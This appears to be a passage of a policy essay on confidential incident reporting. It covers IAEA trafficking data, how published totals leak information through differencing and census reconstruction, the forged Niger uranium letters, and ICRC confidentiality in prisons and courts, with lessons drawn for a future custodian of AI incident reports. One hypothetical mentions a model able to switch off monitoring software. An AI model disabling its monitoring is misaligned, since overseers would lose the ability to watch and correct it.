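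The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) keeps a public database of incidents drawn from open sources. It contains 167 incidents for 2019, according to CNS's *Nuclear Trafficking 2020* (2020). The IAEA's total for that year was 189, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. If confidentiality led governments to report a great many incidents that they hide from the public, one might expect a wider gap. The comparison is weak, though, because the two lists may contain largely different incidents. CNS finds that only six countries publish such incidents regularly and openly, and for most other countries it relies on the press.

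CNS also compares France, one of the six, with Germany. The two countries make similar use of radioactive material, but CNS has far fewer incidents for Germany because its government does not routinely publish them. If Germany reports to the ITDB about as often as France does, the ITDB is receiving information in confidence that the public does not get. If Germany also reports few incidents to the ITDB, the cause could be poor reporting within Germany or reluctance to tell other governments, and it would take more evidence to determine which.

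Some of that evidence may already exist. The guidelines advise each point of contact to keep a national register that includes unreported incidents, such as those awaiting clearance. A register full of incidents that never received clearance would point to secrecy. If the police and the regulator knew of many incidents that were missing from the register, the problem would be how the country passes information to its own point of contact. It would also help to know how often states restrict Part 2. A government worried about who would read its report would have reason to restrict Part 2 before deciding not to report at all, so frequent restrictions would suggest that confidentiality matters to the states that do report. Incidents that are in the newspapers but missing from the ITDB would be harder to blame on secrecy, although a government might still want to avoid confirming them or adding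 details.

The public evidence points more towards detection and paperwork than towards fear of leaks, but it comes mostly from incidents that are not very damaging to admit. In 2024, only three of the 147 reported incidents were likely related to trafficking or malicious use, and most of the others involved things like contaminated scrap or improper disposal. The small number may be accurate, since the IAEA considers confirmed trafficking rare and largely opportunistic. But it would also be small if states reported minor incidents and withheld their worst thefts. The IAEA can test this best because it can compare countries' reports with one another, while outsiders have only the totals.

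## What can published incident totals give away?

The public sees only totals from the ITDB. Although these totals name no one, anyone with two of them can subtract one from the other, and the result is sometimes a figure that the custodian meant to keep private. This technique is called differencing.

By the end of 2023, states had reported 4,243 incidents since 1993, according to the IAEA (2024). The next two year-end totals were 4,390 and 4,626. Subtraction gives 147 new reports for 2024 and 236 for 2025. The Agency already publishes these yearly figures, so this reveals nothing new. If it updated the running total daily, though, outsiders could see when each report arrived and could easily match a rumoured theft to a report that came two days later.

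Someone who saw only the rise from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025 might mistake late reports for a surge in thefts and losses. The 2025 total shows how many reports arrived that year, but not how many incidents happened in it, which earlier years the late reports concern, or which of the 34 reporting states filed them. Nuclear Engineering International gives a long-term average of about 180 incidents a year, which as a crude estimate would make roughly 56 of the 236 reports late. Using the 2024 total as the baseline instead gives 89.

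A more detailed breakdown would narrow the possibilities. For 2006, the Agency disclosed that 150 of the reported incidents had occurred that year and most of the rest in 2005, according to UN News (2007). Explanations of the totals can also reveal information. The Agency attributes the rise in 2006 and 2007 to one state's new reporting practice, so anyone who knows which state it was can estimate how many reports that state added.

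Subtracting an earlier total from a later one reveals new incidents only if the categories stay the same. According to Power Technology, the IAEA reclassified its historic data in 2017 and warns against comparing newer figures directly with older ones. Reports also move between groups as investigations progress, so a change in one group's total may not come from new incidents.

### When only two rivals report

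Suppose two AI companies report serious incidents to a custodian, which publishes only the yearly total. If the total is 9, a company that filed 4 reports can work out that its rival filed 5, even though the custodian kept every report secret. If the total is 4, the company knows that its rival reported nothing, and might wonder whether the rival had no serious incidents or was hiding some.

In the earlier model of when reporting is worthwhile, the originator weighed the harm of exposure against the probability of a leak. Here the other company is certain to learn the count, so a company that this would harm has a reason to report less. Computing the total cryptographically, without a custodian, wouldn't help, because the total itself reveals the count.

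Government statisticians face the same problem with businesses. In *A new threat to economic data*, Goldschlag, an economist who spent nearly 17 years at the US Census Bureau, describes a county with two breweries. If the Bureau published the exact number of brewery workers there, each owner could subtract their own staff to find out how many people the other employs. Goldschlag points out that publishing the number would break the law protecting the confidentiality of businesses' data.

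More reporters make the subtraction harder but not impossible. If all but one of them pool their figures, they can work out the last one's count exactly. A smaller group can still set limits on the others' counts. If 20 of the 34 states that reported to the ITDB in 2025 had filed 215 of the 236 reports, the other 14 would have filed 21 between them, and since each filed at least one, none could have filed more than 8. Calculating that limit requires the number of reporting states, which the Agency also publishes. ITDB members don't need to do this, because they can look up each other's reports. But a custodian that promises to hide who reported has to assume that some of its originators will share their figures.

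### When the count is one

A very small count in a published table can point to a particular event, especially if it covers a rare type of incident in one region.

The ITDB's figures for 2006 include one case of illegal possession of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA publicly identified the case, in which Georgian authorities had seized 79.5 grams of uranium enriched to 89% from a group of criminals in Tbilisi. If the Agency had published only a table with a 1 for highly enriched uranium, many readers would still have connected it to the seizure, because the news media had already covered it. The table would have confirmed the news story and shown that no state had reported another such case for that year.

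Almost every count in an AI custodian's tables would be small. A table of incidents by type and country might show one theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, in a country where only one company trains large models. That would identify the victim as clearly as naming it. Publishing percentages doesn't necessarily help, because readers who know the total can convert them back into counts. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that nearly 4% of thefts were confirmed to be related to trafficking. With 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, that is at most about 29 cases.

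### How harmless tables combine

Figures that are safe separately can be revealing together. Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, extend Goldschlag's example to a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company, and the statisticians never publish a figure for a single business. With invented numbers, they might publish these totals:

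- businesses in North Bend: 50 workers
- businesses in South Bend: 40 workers
- breweries in both towns: 65 workers
- publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: 55 workers

The last two totals add up to 120, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 40 workers leaves 80, so the North Bend brewery has 40. The other three numbers follow by subtraction. Together, the totals reveal the number of workers at all four businesses, even though each total covered two.

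The US Census Bureau tried to recover individual records on a national scale from the tables it had published from the 2010 census (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*). The Bureau had protected the data by swapping some households' records between locations and then publishing only counts. But it published more than 150 billion counts. Many were for census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and some blocks have only one resident.

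The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They treated every published count as an equation and had a computer find a set of records for each block that satisfied all the equations. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The researchers then calculated how much any other solution could differ. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible when they grouped most adult ages into ranges. In one such block, in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables allowed only one set of records for the 16 residents. Anyone can repeat this calculation with public data, so an attacker can know which blocks they have reconstructed correctly.

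The researchers next linked the reconstructed records to names. They gave a simulated attacker a list of people with their addresses, sex and ages, and tested how well the attacker could use the records to infer each person's race and ethnicity. With accurate lists taken from the census itself, the attacker was right 77.9% of the time.

Critics objected that this proves little. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), Ruggles and Van Riper compared the Bureau's early results with the matches expected by chance. Ruggles maintains that the two differed little, and that an investigator who realised most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving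 people different identities.

The national figures support the point about chance. Abowd and colleagues found that guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was right 76.6% of the time, almost as often as the reconstruction. With less accurate commercial lists, guessing was right more often than the reconstruction, 45.9% of the time against 41.2%.

But guessing the most common answer always fails for people who differ from most of their neighbours. In the blocks with only one solution, Abowd and colleagues identified 3.4 million such people who were also the only person of their sex and age group in the block. The reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 95% of them. Abowd and colleagues argue that the proper test is whether an attacker learns something they could not have learned without the person's record. By this test, correctly identifying the one Asian resident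 of a block from their own census answers is a privacy breach, but guessing that someone in a mostly white county is white is not.

This is a convincing answer to the argument about chance. Calculating the alternative solutions also answers Muralidhar's objection for the blocks with only one solution, though not for the other 30%. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, another reply from the Bureau, Jarmin and colleagues (2023) report that Muralidhar's method gives results similar to theirs once they correct the mathematics. The practical danger is less certain, because an attacker would need good lists of names and ages, and neighbours often already know a person's race. The Bureau was also defending the system it had adopted for the 2020 census, and only the Bureau can check the reconstructed answers against the confidential ones.

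The ITDB's public figures are far too coarse for this. The census tables in the experiment contained about 5 billion independent counts for 309 million people, or about 16 per person. The public data file in the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* gives one count per year for each of the three groups, or about one count for every 46 incidents. The risk would grow if the IAEA also broke down incidents by country, material and type.

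### Withholding, merging and delaying figures

When a custodian withholds a small count, readers can often recover it by subtraction. In 2024, states reported 3 incidents in Group I, 21 in Group II and 123 in Group III. If the IAEA had hidden only the 3, anyone could have recovered it from the total (147 − 21 − 123 = 3). To hide it, the Agency would also have to withhold a larger count, such as the 21, even though that figure is harmless. It would also have to avoid publishing running totals for Group I, because the difference between two years' totals would reveal the figure unless reports had moved between groups.

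The custodian could instead use coarser categories. Merging Groups I and II would give a total of 24 incidents, but readers could no longer tell how many were likely to involve trafficking, which is probably what they most want to know. Ranges also give two rivals only limited protection. If the custodian publishes "5 to 9" instead of 9, the company that filed 4 reports still learns that its rival filed between 1 and 5.

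Publishing later makes it harder to match a report with a known event. An annual figure reveals less about timing than a monthly one, and by the time it appears, a company may have fixed the weakness behind an incident. However, delay does not hide how many reports the rival filed, and it postpones any warning the total might provide.

### Adding noise

A custodian can instead add a random number to each total before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for deciding how much randomness is enough. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of the database that differ only in whether they include the thing to be hidden, such as one report. A publication method *M* satisfies the standard if, for every set *S* of possible results,

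Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*],

whichever version is called *D*. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the report as without it. A reader who starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that the report exists can end up at most 73% sure. This holds even if the reader knows every other report, so it also protects against a coalition of all the other reporters.

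A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors the most likely and large ones increasingly rare. The custodian scales the noise to Δ, the largest change that the hidden item could make to the total. *Formal Privacy in Census Data* (Schmutte, 2020) applies this calculation to statistics about very small groups. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. One report changes the total by 1, so with ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. A state that files up to 20 reports can change the total by 20, so hiding its whole contribution requires a standard deviation of about 28.

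| What the noise hides | Standard deviation | Compared with a total of 236 | Compared with a total of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.4 | 0.6% | 16% |
| Up to 20 reports from one state or company | 28 | 12% | 314% |

Noise that hides one report barely affects the ITDB's total, but it hardly protects a state that has filed 20. For all 20 together, the factor of 2.7 becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. Adding enough noise to hide all 20 does protect the state, and the total remains useful. The published figure for 2025 would fall between 176 and 296 in 95% of cases. If the Agency added the same amount of noise to the 2024 total, the published figures would still show an increase about 98% of the time, given the actual rise from 147 to 236.

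If a state files more than 20 reports, the custodian has to count only 20 of them or add more noise. Protection also weakens with each new figure the custodian publishes. A state that reports every year for ten years has a combined ε of 10, and if the custodian published the same total many times with fresh noise, readers could average the noise away.

People may also distrust figures they know have been altered. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis statistics. It made coarser categories the preferred defence and allowed withholding as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, but concedes that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available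 for small areas and groups. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed new results from a major household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organisations that use census data, blames the ban. The delay may partly reflect the effort of changing methods quickly. Goldschlag and Abowd, who both worked on the reconstruction experiment, criticise the ban and expect it to lead to less data, weaker protection or both.

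Even the right to add noise to its totals would help an AI custodian little if only a few companies report to it, because the noise needed to hide one company's reports does not shrink when the total does. If each company may file up to 20 reports, the total has to exceed about 280 before the noise's standard deviation falls below a tenth of the total. With two companies and 9 reports in all, the published figure would often be negative.

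## What happens when a custodian is handed false or unshareable intelligence?

A custodian that guards its files and publishes careful totals can still do harm if the reports it receives are false. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA letters about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The Agency exposed them as forgeries within five weeks. In a longer dispute over Iran, the Agency received intelligence that it could not fully show to Iran, which made the intelligence much harder to test.

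### The Niger letters

In 2001, a foreign intelligence service told the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The CIA later wrote a chronology of the affair for Congress, which appears in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The chronology shows that in February 2002 the CIA had only this source and thought the report lacked crucial details. That September, the British government claimed in a published dossier that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

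The letters surfaced in October 2002, when an Italian journalist brought copies to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted €15,000 for them. The embassy sent them to the State Department, where intelligence analysts soon had doubts about them. The analysts offered copies to the CIA, which did not press for them. In December the State Department published a fact sheet accusing Iraq of hiding efforts to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA had recommended leaving Niger out, but its comments arrived too late.

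On 6 January 2003 Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the United States for details. This was probably not his first request, since Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*, which quotes a senior IAEA official, describes months of pleading. On 27 January the IAEA (2003) told the Security Council that it could not draw a conclusion about the uranium without more specific information. The next day President George W. Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address.

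The United States gave the letters to the IAEA on 4 February, partly because of a loosely worded instruction. The CIA had sent copies to American diplomats with a note that the information could go to the IAEA, and the diplomats took this to mean they could pass on the actual documents. American officials warned the IAEA that they could not confirm the reports.

Baute's team recognised the letters as fakes within a few hours, according to Prospect. One was dated October 2000 but carried the signature of a foreign minister who had been out of office for more than a decade. CNN (2003) reported that this letter was on the letterhead of a 1980s military government, and that sources called the president's signature on another letter "childlike". The supposed sales agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

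The Agency then checked its suspicion further by questioning the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal, and by comparing the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. Outside experts agreed with its conclusion. Baute's office gave the Americans its analysis on 3 March. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded, in a statement published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Four days later the CIA accepted these findings in a memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

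### What made exposure possible

The Agency's staff knew how to test a document, but checking these letters took no rare skill. The senior official told Prospect that anyone using Google could have spotted some of the errors. State Department analysts had also warned the CIA in January that the letters seemed to be forged.

It mattered more that the IAEA had the letters themselves. Until mid-January the CIA's analysts worked from intelligence reports about the deal, which contained few of the telltale errors. When they obtained the letters, they sent them for translation, and the translators did not carry over the mistakes in format and grammar. If the diplomats had read their instruction more strictly and given the IAEA only a summary, Baute's team would have had no letterhead or signature to check.

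An example with invented numbers shows how much access to the originals can matter. Suppose a custodian receives 1,000 documents, half of them forged. If its experts see the originals, they catch 90% of the forgeries and wrongly reject 5% of the genuine documents. Of the 525 that pass, 475 are genuine, or about 90%. If the experts see only summaries, they still reject 5% of the genuine documents but catch only 20% of the forgeries. Then 875 documents pass and about 54% of them are genuine, barely more than the 50% before any check.

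The Agency was also independent of the governments that supplied the letters. Its Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions, whereas the State Department's analysts worked for a government that was making the accusation, and their doubts stayed inside it. The Agency also had a public forum, because the Security Council had asked it for regular updates. When ElBaradei used it, he identified the suppliers of the documents only as "a number of States". A custodian can therefore expose a false report and still protect the identity of whoever passed it on, who may also have been deceived.

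### What exposure did not achieve

Inspections in Iraq stopped on 17 March, ten days after ElBaradei's statement, and the invasion began three days later. The uranium had been a minor part of the American case. The CIA told Congress in April that its judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme had rested mainly on other purchases, such as aluminium tubes that might be used in enrichment machines. ElBaradei had also disputed that evidence in his statement. He said that the tubes were probably for rockets and that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived weapons programme, but no government had to act on the Agency's public corrections.

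The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), written after the invasion, cautioned that the forged letters did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. According to the chronology from the Office of the Vice President, Britain said it had other evidence, which it had not shared even with the CIA.

A British inquiry under Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, backed the claim that Iraq had sought uranium abroad in its July 2004 report. The Washington Times (2004) quotes its finding that everyone accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. Iraq had told the IAEA about such a visit and suggested that the visit might have started the story. A visit alone doesn't show what the officials wanted. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the US Senate's inquiry criticised the CIA for not obtaining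 and examining the letters sooner, and found that American intelligence agencies had overstated what they knew about Iraq's attempts to buy uranium. By June 2003 the CIA no longer thought that it had enough other evidence to support the claim. Britain may have had better evidence, but outsiders couldn't check because it was secret.

### Evidence that the accused cannot examine

The "alleged studies" papers put Iran in a similar position. They contained intelligence about supposed Iranian research connected with nuclear weapons, including work on a missile warhead. The suppliers limited what the Agency could show Iran, so Iran had to answer evidence it could not fully examine.

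The details that make a document testable are often the same ones that reveal its source. Suppose the evidence is a memo that six officials received. If the accused government sees the whole memo, it can point out that one of the six had retired before it was written, the kind of mistake that showed the Niger letters were forged. But it can also start looking for the leak among the six. If the supplier removes the names, the date and the handwriting, the source is safer, but the accused government can do little more than deny the claim. A guilty government would deny it too, so the custodian learns almost nothing from the denial.

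The Agency accepts such material because of what it missed in Iraq before 1991. Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna, recount in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020) how Hans Blix, then Director General, made the case to the Board of Governors in December 1991. Inspectors had found Iraq's secret nuclear sites with the help of outside information. Blix argued that if they had relied on what Baghdad told them, the Agency would have been a "paper tiger". He conceded that governments might supply intelligence for ulterior motives, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake. He proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him receive the intelligence and advise him on whether to use it.

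Western governments supported Blix, but the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, feared that the Agency would legitimize spying and undermine respect for states' sovereignty. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to obtain additional information but did not adopt Blix's call for all members to report what they knew about violations elsewhere.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the Agency's practice as of 2014. Intelligence and other information from third parties are a very small part of what the Agency uses, while states send it around 700,000 entries a year about their own nuclear material. Its experts assess each piece of outside information and compare it with everything else they know about the country. If they want to follow it up, they first approach the state concerned.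 The Agency has found some of this information accurate and some not credible, and reports that its follow-up resolves most cases.

The procedure is reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Agency follows it. The volume figures are also less reassuring than they seem, because a single tip can start a major dispute. Maslov and Ustinov argue that information from third parties lay behind almost all of the Board's findings that states had broken their safeguards agreements.

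In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents about a secret Iranian nuclear weapons programme. Israel shared them with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that September Netanyahu complained publicly that the Agency had not asked Iran a single question about them. Its Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied that the Agency did not take any information at face value. In 2020 his successor, Rafael Grossi, reported that the Agency had asked Iran to explain possible undeclared nuclear activities and to let inspectors visit two places. His reports did not mention the documents directly.

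Iran objected that the Agency had not properly justified its requests, and that passing on papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not entitle it to make those requests. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to grant access, with Russia and China voting against. Amano's refusal to be hurried suggests some independence from the supplier. But the Agency exercised its caution in private, so that caution could not reassure a government that already distrusted the source.

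Russia wants the Agency to rely on intelligence only when its staff are prepared to defend it in open discussion with member states. Maslov and Ustinov say Western states dismiss this as micromanagement. A senior American official warned that Russia's position would undo decades of progress in strengthening safeguards.

Russia's rule is more convincing for conclusions than for planning inspections. A government facing referral to the Security Council has a strong claim to see the evidence, and the rule would give the Agency a reason to discard papers as weak as the Niger letters. But inspectors who use a tip only to decide where to look can later rely on what they find there. If they had to defend every tip openly, states would probably offer fewer of them. Carnegie and Carson found that states gave the Agency more intelligence once it protected such material better. The rule could then shield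 a state that was hiding something. Russia, which voted against the request for access, also has its own interest in how such disputes end.

### Ways to test a claim without exposing its source

The best protection is for the custodian to collect its own evidence, as inspectors do when they follow up a tip. This would sometimes be easier for a custodian for AI incidents. If a company reported that a model could switch off a piece of monitoring software, the custodian could test the claim itself if it had access to the software and a similar model.

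A custodian that cannot collect its own evidence may look for a second source, but both sources can turn out to rely on the same evidence. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France, too, believed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Baute later told American diplomats that the French had based their assessment on the same letters.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 80%. If the second source has only read the same papers as the first, the chance stays at 50%. Intelligence services often hide their sources from one another, so two services may each mistake the other's copy for confirmation. A custodian that receives material from both can compare the wording and notice the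 overlap, but only if they let it see enough of the text.

Custodians can also grade what they receive. Many intelligence services grade a source's reliability from A to F and the information separately from 1 to 6, because a reliable source can pass on a false document in good faith. Grades help only if they stay attached to the claim. The American briefing in February 2003 warned that the reports were unconfirmed, but the CIA omitted that warning when it described the same reports to a US senator later that month. A custodian could refuse to pass on any claim without its grade, though it could not stop a recipient from repeating the claim without it.

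Giving the accused a chance to reply is fair and can produce new evidence. In the Niger case, the two accused governments described their dealings with each other, and the Agency could compare the forgeries with Niger's official correspondence. If a supplier won't release a document, the custodian could ask permission to show the accused a retyped version, or to let them read the original under supervision without taking a copy. A retyped page hides handwriting and printer marks but keeps the names and dates that an innocent government could disprove. It won't protect a source if very few people knew the contents. A guilty government can also learn from the questions what inspectors suspect, so the Agency's practice of approaching the state first may give that government time to clean up a site before anyone takes a sample.

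## How does the Red Cross use confidentiality with detaining powers?

Unlike the IAEA, which reports on a state to other states, the ICRC normally reports on a prison only to the government that runs it. Its delegates visit prisoners of war, interned civilians and people in custody for political or security reasons. The detaining power, the authority that holds these people, learns what is wrong without its enemies or the press finding out. In return, it lets in the delegates, who see prisoners few other outsiders can reach and can try to stop abuse while it is still happening.

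The Red Cross gets sensitive information from both the detaining power and its prisoners, who often want opposite things done with it. The detaining power lets the Red Cross into its prison but would usually prefer that nobody hear about the conditions inside. A prisoner who describes a beating may want it made public, or may be terrified that the guards will find out who talked.

The ICRC (2016) argues that governments and armed groups would shut delegates out if they expected their findings to turn up in court. Confidentiality also protects the delegates, who work in war zones without armed guards. In *Humanitarian organizations and international criminal tribunals, or trying to square the circle*, La Rosa (2006) points to attacks on aid workers in Uganda just after the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued its first arrest warrants there. She thinks the attacks suggest that people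 who fear prosecution see aid workers as possible informants. La Rosa was an ICRC legal adviser, and the timing of the attacks doesn't prove the motive. But a suspect would have an obvious reason to want such witnesses gone.

### A visit, step by step

In a war between states, the Geneva Conventions oblige each side to let the ICRC visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a civil war, the ICRC can only offer to visit. Either way, before it starts, it insists that its delegates have access to every place of detention, every detainee the agreement covers and all the premises that detainees use. Delegates must be free to interview detainees of their choice in private and to return as often as necessary. The authorities must also supply a full list of detainees or let the delegates draw one up.

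Suppose guards on the night shift at a prison beat detainees during questioning. Red Cross delegates, who often bring a doctor or an engineer, first meet the prison's managers, collect the list of detainees and hear how the prison works. Staff then show them around the building, including the kitchens, punishment cells and interrogation rooms. The delegates are unlikely to discover the beatings on the tour, but they see where beatings could happen.

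Delegates then interview detainees in private. When a detainee describes a beating, the delegate asks whether the ICRC may raise it with the authorities, and the ICRC does so only with the detainee's express and informed consent. This is originator consent, and it lets the detainee, who has the most to lose, decide whether the ICRC passes the information on. The delegates also check the account against other interviews and their own observations, because one person's memory may be unreliable.

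Leaving out a detainee's name may not be enough to protect him. If the guards questioned only one person that week, any mention of a beating identifies him. The delegates can reduce this danger by interviewing many people, including some with no complaints, and by waiting to raise an allegation until several detainees have described the same thing.

At the end of the visit, the delegates discuss their findings and recommendations with the managers, and the ICRC later sends the authorities a confidential report. Follow-up visits let delegates check that the people they interviewed are still there and ask how the guards have treated them since. The ICRC's *Respect for the life and dignity of the detainees* describes how delegates register detainees whom they consider vulnerable, to keep them from disappearing between visits. A single visit could leave a detainee worse off than no visit, since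 the guards would have a reason to punish him and nobody would come back to check. In *Protection of detainees*, Aeschlimann, who ran the ICRC's protection division, ties the success of visits to applying the same strict method everywhere.

In 2017, according to the ICRC, its delegates made 4,411 visits to 1,437 places of detention, which held some 940,000 people. The ICRC followed about 35,000 detainees individually, less than 4% of the total, so most prisoners depend on general improvements rather than individual follow-up.

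### When the ICRC speaks out

The ICRC publishes its rules for breaking its silence, so that governments know what to expect. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) makes confidentiality depend on the authorities' commitment to take its recommendations into account. If the prison in the example ignores the report on the beatings, delegates can take the matter to a higher level of government. If that fails too, the ICRC can quietly ask another government with influence over the detaining power to help. It can share confidential findings with that government, but only as far as strictly necessary and only if it has every reason to believe that the government will keep them secret.

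The next step is a public statement that the dialogue is going badly. The statement may name the problem in general terms but leaves out the details and the recommendations. It is partly meant to stop people from mistaking the ICRC's silence for approval.

Finally, the ICRC can publicly condemn specific violations, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated.
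- Delegates have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Confidential efforts have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The ICRC has also long reserved the right to publish a whole report if a government releases a misleading part of it.

The rules don't specify how long a government can delay, or how many reports it can ignore, before the ICRC may go public. This lets the ICRC judge each prison separately, but a government can spend a long time promising improvements before it faces any publicity. The threat of publicity is also much weaker than the IAEA's threat, because the ICRC cannot refer a state to the UN Security Council.

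### The interpreter who wanted to testify

Courts pose a different danger to the exchange, because a judge might order the ICRC to reveal what it promised to keep secret. The leading case began when prosecutors at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter to testify against Blagoje Simić and others. The interpreter was willing, so the judges had to decide whether they could hear the evidence over the ICRC's objection, not whether to compel it.

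The prosecution argued that the ICRC had no legal right to silence its former staff. Extracts in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* show that the prosecution took the danger to prison visits seriously but wanted the judges to weigh it case by case, excluding a witness only in exceptional circumstances and otherwise relying on protective measures. The ICRC replied that the tribunal should admit such evidence only if the crimes were of the utmost gravity, the prosecution could not bring the case without it, and admitting it would not harm the ICRC's work. The last condition would exclude almost all such evidence, since the ICRC thinks that testimony by its staff endangers its access in general.

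In July 1999 the majority went further and refused to weigh confidentiality against the need for evidence. The judges reasoned that the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC tasks that require access to prisons, that access depends on trust, and that trust depends on confidentiality. States that joined the conventions had therefore accepted a duty to keep ICRC information out of judicial proceedings. The judges added that ratification by 188 states, and the general practice of those states, had made this a rule of customary law that also bound the tribunal. Because the rule had no exception for important evidence, the court had no reason to weigh the two interests or consider protective measures.

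The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that this witness should not testify but doubted that the rule was absolute. States had promised the ICRC immunity in their own courts, he wrote, and it was "an enormous step" to assume that they meant international criminal courts too. The first of these courts for grave breaches of the conventions appeared almost half a century after the conventions. He wrote that judges might need to make the final decision about a delegate's evidence when it is vital to prove that an accused person is innocent, or to prove guilt in a trial of exceptional importance.

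Hunt is more convincing than the majority on what states had agreed to, but a practical argument supports the absolute rule. Delegates have to promise confidentiality before they enter a prison, years before any trial, and a suspicious warden has less reason to trust a promise that a judge may later set aside. A judge also sees how the testimony would help the trial, but not how it would harm prisoners elsewhere. But this doesn't answer Hunt's first case. Under an absolute rule, a court could convict someone the ICRC knows to be innocent, unless the ICRC chose to speak.

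### From one ruling to written law

States wrote a similar protection into the ICC's rules in 2002. Under Rule 73(4), the court must treat as privileged anything the ICRC obtained through its work, including what its present and former staff know. The privilege does not cover the ICRC's public statements and documents, and it ends if the ICRC waives it or, after consultations, does not object in writing to disclosure. Rule 73(5) lets the court use the same evidence if another source acquired it independently, so the detainee in the example can still testify about his own beating. If the judges consider ICRC information to be of great importance to a case, Rule 73(6) requires them to consult the ICRC and discuss, among other things, whether they could get the evidence elsewhere and what justice and the victims require.

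The court can use the consultation to try to persuade the ICRC, but the ICRC makes the final decision. The ICRC describes its own test for waiving immunity as strict. It must judge that immunity would impede justice and that a waiver would not damage its operations anywhere in the world, and only its most senior officials can decide.

No other organisation has this privilege at the ICC. La Rosa explains that other humanitarian groups must show that their information deserves protection, or can give it to the prosecutor in confidence solely as a lead to new evidence. The Yugoslavia tribunal based its ruling on the ICRC's unique role in the Geneva Conventions, so a new custodian, including one for AI incidents, could not count on the same immunity.

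The ICC's rules do not bind national courts, so the ICRC negotiates agreements with individual governments, and some states pass laws of their own. By April 2015 the ICRC had privileges and immunities in 103 countries. These generally protect its staff from legal process and its archives from search. Recent agreements also bar the government from showing others the confidential ICRC documents it receives, or allowing anyone to use them in court, without the ICRC's written consent.

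### The Guantanamo reports

The dispute at Guantanamo Bay was over the government's copy of the ICRC's reports. The United States is trying five men there who are accused of planning the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their lawyers asked to inspect the detention site, and prosecutors replied, among other things, that the ICRC already visited it regularly. The lawyers then asked for the ICRC's correspondence with the Department of Defense, hoping that a decade of reports on the men's treatment would help persuade a jury not to sentence them to death.

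The ICRC objected by telephone in February 2013, in a letter in March and in a motion filed in April with the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary (2013). It claimed an absolute privilege under customary international law. At a hearing in June, defence lawyer Walter Ruiz told the judge, James Pohl, that he knew of no other way to get the information, PBS reported. The chief prosecutor agreed that disclosure would harm the ICRC's mission, according to the legal website Lawfare, but Pohl wondered why the ICRC should be able to choose which defence officials could read its reports.

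Pohl rejected the absolute privilege on 6 November 2013. In his order, which appears in Dvaladze's *United States of America v. Khalid Shaikh Mohammad et al*, he found no American statute or precedent that creates one and called the international rulings inconsistent. He considered a traditional American test for privileges, which has four questions: whether the communications were confidential, whether the relationship needs confidentiality, whether society should foster the relationship, and whether disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the trial. The first three favoured the ICRC. On the fourth, Pohl stressed that these defendants faced execution, whereas those in the Yugoslavia cases had faced only prison.

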